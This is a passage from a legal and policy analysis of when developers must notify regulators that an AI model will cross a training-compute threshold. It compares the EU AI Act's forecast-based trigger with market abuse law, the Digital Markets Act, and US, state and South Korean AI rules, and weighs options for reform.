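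This standard is close to "reasonably likely" in the Commission's AI guidelines and may be lower. The hypothetical developer's 39% chance of crossing 10^25 FLOP is arguably a realistic prospect. But the AI Act requires knowledge that the model *will* cross. The legislators chose this stronger wording even though the looser wording of market abuse law was available, so *Geltl* doesn't justify applying its probability standard to Article 52.

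The Court's method transfers better. It compared the different language versions, looked at the purpose of the law and rejected a test so strict that it would defeat that purpose. The same approach would count against reading "becomes known" as requiring complete certainty, but it wouldn't allow a court to ignore the word "will".

The Court also refused to lower the required probability for events with a larger effect on the price. Under the definition of inside information, a company had to consider precision and effect on the price separately. Article 52 doesn't link the probability that a model will cross the threshold to the harm it might do either. Requiring earlier notice of more dangerous models might be sensible, but the legislators would have to write that into the Act.

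The test in *Geltl* depends on the factors existing at the time, so a resignation that later falls through can still have been a realistic prospect, and one that goes ahead wasn't necessarily foreseeable from the first conversation. Similarly, a model's crossing 10^25 FLOP in February doesn't prove that its developer knew in December that it would.

### The EU's retreat from early disclosure

The Court held in *Geltl* that an intermediate step, such as the agreement of 18 July, could itself be inside information. Companies then had to publish such steps, and could delay only if publication would harm a legitimate interest, the delay was unlikely to mislead the public, and they could keep the matter confidential, as summarised in Chambers' *ESMA consults on revised MAR guidelines ahead of Listing Act disclosure reforms*.

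The European Union's Listing Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2809 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), changed this. Since 5 June 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *Amendments to EU MAR*, companies need only publish the final event in a drawn-out process. Plesner's *ESMA publishes consultation paper on its draft technical advice* quotes the new text, which requires companies to publish final events "as soon as possible after they have occurred". The exemption for intermediate steps ends if the company can no longer keep them confidential, according to Lexgo's *EU Listing Act key changes to the Market Abuse Regulation*. The change applies only to publication, so insiders still can't trade on their knowledge of an intermediate step.

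The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2026) lists final events for common processes. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 16 July 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026). Under its recitals, if a company has two boards and the supervisory board has to approve the matter, the supervisory board's decision is the relevant one. Daimler would therefore probably have had to publish only after the vote on 28 July if the new rules had applied.

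So the EU moved the trigger for market disclosure from forecasts towards completed events in the same year that it adopted a forecast trigger for AI models. The two choices are compatible. A public announcement of a plan that later fails can mislead investors, and the European Commission describes the Listing Act's changes as a way to reduce companies' administrative burden and give them more legal certainty. A notice to the AI Office is confidential and is meant to give early warning, which the Office would lose if it were notified only after a model had crossed the compute threshold.

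The Commission could usefully copy the list of events by stating which decisions normally make it "known" that a model will cross the threshold, such as fixing the number of training tokens or approving an extension. Developers would then have less reason to argue about the day it became known. The market rules also deal with companies that might delay a formal decision. Under their recitals, the supervisory board should decide as soon as possible after the management board, and companies must be able to explain to the regulator, on request, why they chose a particular moment. A similar rule would help against developers that approve a longer run in small steps, if it also covered decisions that engineers carry out before anyone signs them.

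### Thresholds without forecasts

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, contains an earlier notification duty that appears similar to the one in Article 52. Article 3(3) of the Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) requires a company to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within 2 months" after it meets the Act's thresholds. These include 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and the company must have reached both in each of the last three financial years. McCallum, Babinet and Wolf (2022) point out in *The Digital Markets Act* that companies have to assess for themselves whether they meet the thresholds.

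| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the notice period | The company meets the thresholds | The model meets the threshold, or it becomes known that it will |
| Latest notice | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| Figures | Past users and finances | Past or forecast compute |
| Time for the Commission to answer the company's objections | 45 working days to reject them or open an investigation | No deadline |
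| Start of the main duties | Up to 6 months after designation | When the model crosses, according to the guidelines |

The AI Act and the platform law both require notice "without delay and in any event within" a set period, and both let a company contest the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments". The drafters of the AI Act seem to have worked from the platform law and added "becomes known that it will be met". This is good evidence that the added words matter, because if they covered only models that had already crossed the threshold, Article 52 would do no more than the sentence it was based on.

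The Digital Markets Act does use forecasts elsewhere, but the Commission makes them. It can designate a company that doesn't meet the numerical thresholds if, among other things, the company will foreseeably have an entrenched position in the near future. It must consider foreseeable developments, including planned mergers. The Commission therefore doesn't need to establish what a company knew about its own future. This approach would work badly for training compute, because a developer can plan and finish a training run in a few months without anyone outside noticing, whereas outsiders can watch a platform gain users over several years.

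The platform law is better at correcting old decisions. Under Article 4, the Commission can change or withdraw a designation if the facts change substantially or if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. In March 2024, Meta used this provision to ask the Commission to remove Marketplace, its service for buying and selling goods, from Meta's designation, saying it had excluded business users. The Commission agreed in April 2025, after finding that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024, according to its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

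Once its model has crossed 10^25 FLOP, a developer can't do what Meta did, because it can't undo operations its chips have already performed. Before the crossing, it can still shorten the run. A procedure like Article 4 would therefore suit a notice based on a forecast, but the Commission would have to decide in much less than the 13 months it took over Marketplace. It was faster with Apple, which notified it on 27 November 2025 that its advertising and maps services met the thresholds, but argued that neither was an important gateway between businesses and users. The Commission agreed ten weeks later, but even that is longer than the hypothetical model's pre-training run.

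### Protecting honest forecasts

US securities law gives the most protection to companies whose forecasts prove wrong. Listed companies often forecast their sales or profits, and investors used to sue when results fell short. Congress responded in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 by creating a safe harbour, a rule that shields conduct meeting set conditions.

The safe harbour protects a company's forecast in either of two main situations. The first is when the company labels the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the result differ. The second is when the investor can't prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. The protection applies to private lawsuits, not to enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering.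 The safe harbour itself creates no duty to update a forecast.

The AI Act has no equivalent, but a developer could still borrow the practice of giving specific warnings. For example, it could write "We will double post-training if scores are still rising on 12 February, which would bring the total to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP" rather than the uninformative "Actual compute may vary". The AI Office would then know what to watch for, and the developer would have a record of being open about the risk.

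Copying the safe harbour would be a mistake. It protects companies whose forecasts prove wrong, but the main risk under Article 52 is that a developer won't notify the regulator at all. And if compute forecasts didn't need updating, a developer could honestly estimate 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, extend the run past the threshold a week later and still claim protection. A safe harbour for training compute would have to require developers to keep their forecasts current and send a notice once their plans crossed the threshold.

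## What triggers have other AI laws used, and what are the trade-offs?

Outside the EU, no AI law in force appears to require notice of a particular model because of a compute forecast. The United States came closest with a 2023 executive order and a 2024 proposed rule to implement it, but neither survives. California, New York and South Korea use training compute mainly to decide which developers or systems have safety duties, so their authorities may not hear about a model until its developer releases it. The main compute threshold in each of these rules is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The 2023 order also set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

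### Notice of planned training

Executive Order 14110 applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" certain powerful models. They had to report "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training, according to the text on GovInfo, the US government's document archive. The order gave no deadline beyond requiring reports "on an ongoing basis". Although it covered planned activities, its default threshold applied to any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A literal reader could argue that no plan was reportable, because a planned model hasn't been trained yet. Article 52 of the AI Act has a similar mismatch, because a provider reporting a forecast must demonstrate that the requirement "has been met".

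The Commerce Department's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), avoided this problem by attaching the threshold to an activity that a company can plan as well as carry out, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. A company would have had to notify the department if it was conducting such a run or "plans, within six months," to conduct one. Notices would have been due each year on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each covering the following six months. The department would then have sent questions about matters such as security and test results. Companies would have had 30 days to answer them and 14 days to correct an incomplete filing.

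"Plans" is easier to apply than "known". A company can plan a run that never happens, so cancelling the run doesn't put in doubt whether the duty ever existed. But people could still dispute whether the word covers conditional plans, such as doubling post-training if scores keep rising.

The proposal also took a definition of "knowledge" from US export control rules, where it includes awareness of a high probability that something will happen, but none of the proposed duties seems to have used the word. A similar definition in the AI Act would settle much of the argument over "becomes known", because it requires more than "reasonably likely" and less than certainty.

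President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), and no final rule appears to have followed. The department collected some information under the order through a mandatory survey it sent to companies in January 2024.

### Coverage from the start of training

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers". The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page quotes the definition, which includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. A developer that intends to use that much compute is therefore covered only once it has started training.

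A developer therefore has to forecast its compute to know whether the law covers it, but doesn't have to send the forecast to anyone. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*, the developer's duties include publishing a report before it makes a new frontier model available to others, sending the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and reporting serious safety incidents. Some of these duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

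New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definition of a frontier developer and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It also adds a registration duty. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts but doesn't have to mention any model, so filing it doesn't necessarily give the regulator notice of a planned training run. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change.

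The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would create a similar federal register. It would bar large developers from developing a frontier model without a disclosure statement. A developer would count as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to register within 90 days of first qualifying, or within a year of the law's enactment if that is later. A developer that had just qualified could therefore finish a short training run before it had to register.

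The bill's definition of a frontier developer also omits the words "intends to use". It covers a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. This is less clear than California's wording, because it could cover a run from its first day if the planned compute is above the threshold, or only once the run has used that much.

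An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices "at the start of training as reasonably assessed by the developer", according to a California State Assembly analysis. Because the bill used prices from the start of training, later price changes couldn't have moved a model across the threshold, but a decision to train for longer could have. Unlike Article 52, the bill would also have given courts a standard for judging honest mistakes, because the developer's assessment had to be reasonable.

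Both state laws face some legal uncertainty. A federal executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests these two could be prime targets. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties of this kind, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

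### Compute already used, and finished models

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree, safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). Both took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the government's draft safety notice combined this threshold with risk criteria and required companies to submit the results of their safety measures.

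"Cumulative" suggests a running total, which a developer can read from its logs. But the duties concern AI *systems*, so they may begin only once a company has a system to offer. None of these summaries includes a duty to report a forecast. A Korean developer might still want to forecast its compute so it can prepare its safety measures in time, but an inaccurate forecast would not break any rule.

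Some American proposals concern finished models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This design needs no forecast because a developer can measure a model's training compute by the time the model is ready to sell. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were still pressing for a vote on AI legislation in September 2026.

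Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for companies to offer models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* contrasts this with Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a bill that would make government access compulsory. The bill defines covered models by their capabilities instead of by compute. That may identify dangerous models better, but a developer can't measure the capabilities of a model it hasn't trained. Any duty to give notice before training would then depend on a capability forecast, which is usually harder to make than a compute forecast.

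### When would each authority learn of the same model?

Suppose the hypothetical developer settles on a plan to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on 21 December 2026. It starts pre-training on 11 January 2027, and its running total passes 10^25 FLOP on 15 February. Training ends on 22 February, and the model goes on sale on 1 April. To compare only the timing, assume that every rule has the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and covers this developer, and that the proposed rules are already in force.

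| Rule | What starts the duty or coverage | When the authority learns of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal (abandoned) | A plan for the next six months | 15 October 2026 if the company already planned the run, otherwise 15 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, on the settled-plan reading | A plan that would cross | By 4 January 2027 |
| California and New York | The start of training, with intent to cross | By 1 April 2027, from the public report |
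| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The start of training | By 1 April 2027, from the public report |
| South Korea | The cumulative total | Some time after 15 February 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | A planned release | 2 March 2027 at the earliest |
| Hawley–Blumenthal (bill) | A finished model above the threshold | Before 1 April 2027 |

Executive Order 14110 isn't in the table because it gave no date from which to calculate one.

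The state laws and the FRONTIER Act could reveal something earlier if the developer is large, because it would have to send summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally. But the public report may omit training compute, which isn't on New York's list of required contents. That list includes the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

The Commerce proposal had the longest look-ahead, but notice could still come late because it was due on fixed dates. If the developer had settled its plan on 18 January and started training a week later, it would have finished on 8 March, more than five weeks before the next notice was due on 15 April. Article 52 works better for short runs decided at short notice, because its two weeks start from the decision.

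### What early notice is for

As an argument for early notice, Heim's point about protecting a model from theft during training shows only that the developer, not the regulator, needs to know early. New York requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased models, but doesn't require notice of each run. California also treats early certainty as something developers need. When its technology department reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider how far people can tell before training whether the law covers them, "with an aim toward allowing earlier determinations if possible".

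Advance notice helps if the regulator can use the time to find staff with the right skills, schedule an evaluation, or ask how the developer will protect the model. The case for notice is strongest where a government can intervene during training. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The department's register would list companies but not training runs, so the Secretary might not know there was one to suspend. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring the very largest developers to hire a licensed outside assessor, who would have to report an imminent risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

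The EU's powers over an unreleased model are uncertain, so early notice mostly helps its regulators prepare. That is useful, but it wouldn't justify a heavy burden on developers.

The Commerce Department wanted to know how many American companies were building or planning advanced models, so that the government could judge whether the defence industry would be able to use them. A few cancelled plans do little harm to such a survey, but a regulator that treats each notice as the start of a safety case wastes more effort when a planned model is never built.

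### Three objections

The further ahead a law requires notice, the more false alarms it will cause, because plans are still rough six months before a run and some projects will shrink or be cancelled. How much work those false alarms create depends on what a notice must contain, though the usual reply is that a notice takes little work. Commerce estimated that its scheme would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies and that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each. Most of that time would presumably go on the follow-up questions, and a notice that gave only a compute figure and an expected start date would take far less.

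Early plans are also valuable to competitors and spies. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive", promised to keep it confidential under the Defense Production Act and asked the public how to store it. Its proposal had companies send their notices by email, which raises security concerns. New York exempts risk assessments and incident reports from its public records law and limits which officials can see them. Such rules reduce the risk of a leak but don't remove it. The best additional protection is probably to collect less information, since a regulator can prepare for a model without knowing its architecture or the source of its data.

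The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a forecast trigger rewards low forecasts. A developer that predicts 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP has nothing to report in the EU, while a more candid one that predicts 1.02 × 10^25 must notify the Commission. Heim argues that compute thresholds are hard to evade because a developer that uses less compute will generally get a less capable model. That is a good reply to worries about developers that actually use less compute, but not about those that only forecast less, because a low forecast doesn't make the model less capable.

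Outside checks by cloud companies would help a little. Heim points out that these companies can see when a customer has used more compute than a threshold, without seeing the model or its data. The 2023 order would have gone further by requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their services to train a large model. But cloud companies can see only what customers book and use, not their plans for a particular model, and they can't see what developers do on chips they own.

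### Forecasts with a corrected final figure

The simplest improvement would be to require companies to report a final compute figure after every notice based on a forecast, even if the model ends up below the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest staged notices, which come close to this. A final figure would let the regulator close its file on a model that never crossed the threshold, which Article 52 has no procedure for. The regulator would also collect pairs of forecasts and results, which almost nobody outside the companies has now. A few dozen pairs would show whether the Commission's 30% margin is generous or tight.

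The arrangement would also suit developers. A duty to correct the figure later makes it easier for a regulator to accept estimates at the start, as requested in the *Key concerns* submission to the 2025 consultation on the EU guidelines.

A trigger based on forecast compute never brings in developers whose forecast is just below the threshold. The Commerce proposal dealt with part of this problem. For seven quarters after reporting a run, a company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm that each quarter. To hide a plan during that time, it would have had to make a false statement instead of keeping quiet. The requirement would not have applied to a developer approaching the threshold for the first time, because it had never filed a report.

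### Milestones and a lower reporting line

Milestones can be set by calendar date, project stage or the amount of compute used. Quarterly dates are easy to administer, but a whole run can start and finish between two of them. Project stages, such as the end of pre-training, are useful milestones because by then the developer knows most of its total training compute and has a model to test. However, a team that moves back and forth between stages could dispute when one ended.

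Compute milestones avoid that argument. A developer could have to report when its running total reaches, say, 8 × 10^24 FLOP, whatever it has forecast. It could read this from its logs, and a low forecast wouldn't help it. The warning it gives depends on the speed of the cluster, though:

| Cluster | Compute per day (FLOP) | Time from 8 × 10^24 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothetical developer's 8,192 chips | 2.8 × 10^23 | 7 days |
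| 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation | 3.4 × 10^24 | 14 hours |

A lower threshold based on the running total of training compute works for smaller developers but is almost useless for the largest. That may be acceptable, because the largest developers' main models are so far above the main threshold that an ordinary forecast will easily show that they will cross it. Because the two triggers have different weaknesses, a law could use both.

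The lower line could instead apply to forecasts, like the reporting band in US air pollution law. Developers would still have an incentive to forecast just below that line, for example at 7.9 × 10^24. But a developer planning to cross the higher line would have to understate its plan by a fifth to hide this, and an error that large is harder to pass off as honest. The extra notices seem a reasonable trade-off if they create no other duties.

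### Duties for developers instead of models

New York originally planned to use a compute-based test to identify large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced it with California's $500 million revenue test. A company knows its revenue for the previous year, so it can apply this test without forecasting.

The state laws still rely partly on compute forecasts, because a large developer must first be a frontier developer, and that status can depend on a forecast. But a developer that "has trained" one frontier model stays covered, so the forecast matters mainly for its first frontier model. After that, the developer must publish a report when it releases each new frontier model, and by then the training compute is known.

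This design misses small companies that train large models. The chip time for the hypothetical developer's plan of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $15 million, which a start-up could pay with investors' money while earning almost nothing. With so little revenue, it would never count as a large developer in California or New York, whatever the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's spending test covers companies that invest heavily before they have much revenue, but its $1 billion threshold is far more than this developer would spend. Small companies like this one are the most likely to have forecasts near the EU threshold, so a revenue test removes the forecasting problem largely by excluding them.

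A register of companies also contains no information about what they are training. Combining triggers would probably work better. Large developers would list their planned training runs above the threshold every quarter and report any run they add between lists. Smaller developers would report a model when its forecast compute or running total passes a lower threshold, and all developers would report a final compute figure. The Commission could encourage parts of this through its guidelines and informal contacts with providers, but it couldn't make them compulsory without a change to the Act.

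### What would a higher EU threshold change?

There is no official count of models above 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives figures of about 30 public models in April 2025 and 165 by the end of 2028. Steady growth between those dates would mean roughly 65 by December 2026. This interpolation fits Bertuzzi's report that observers were expecting tens of new models. Nobody seems to have counted the models just below the threshold, and their developers have little reason to publish exact figures.

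The Commission is reviewing the threshold. An internal note from February 2026 listed the review among the Commission's priorities for the year's secondary legislation, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to the wider criteria for identifying systemic risk, which suggests that compute will remain the main test for some time. Bertuzzi reported two months later that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission appears not to have published a new figure by early December.

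If the Commission adopted 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, the hypothetical developer's model would be at a tenth of the threshold, so small forecasting errors would not matter. With the same 30% margin, forecasts between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^26 FLOP would leave it uncertain whether a model would cross the threshold. Training runs of that size would take 54 to 100 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation and cost roughly $97 million to $180 million at the price Heim assumed. Companies that can spend that much on one model can also afford staff to forecast its compute carefully. But their forecasts may not be more accurate if they devote a larger share of compute to reinforcement learning, as xAI apparently did with Grok 4.

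The change would also bring the EU threshold into line with the American and Korean ones, but developers still couldn't use the same compute count everywhere. The Commission counts compute used to generate synthetic data. The definitions in California and New York include the original training run and later modifications such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but don't mention synthetic data. The same model could therefore be above 10^26 under the EU's rules and below it under California's.

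While the review continues, some providers have to guess the threshold as well as their compute. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP planned for late 2027 is far above the present threshold but would be well below the new one. Under a sensible rule in the FRONTIER Act, the government could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to duties arising after that. If the Commission raises its own threshold, it should also state what happens to notices that providers have already sent about models between the old and new thresholds.

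Relief for mid-sized developers might not last. As chips get cheaper, companies like the hypothetical developer will eventually plan runs near 10^26 and face the same forecasting problem, unless the threshold has moved again. The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years. California's technology department must recommend any changes to the state's definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. One of the department's criteria is that outsiders should be able to verify whether a developer is covered. This may conflict with its aim of settling that question earlier, because the only evidence before training starts is usually the developer's own plan.
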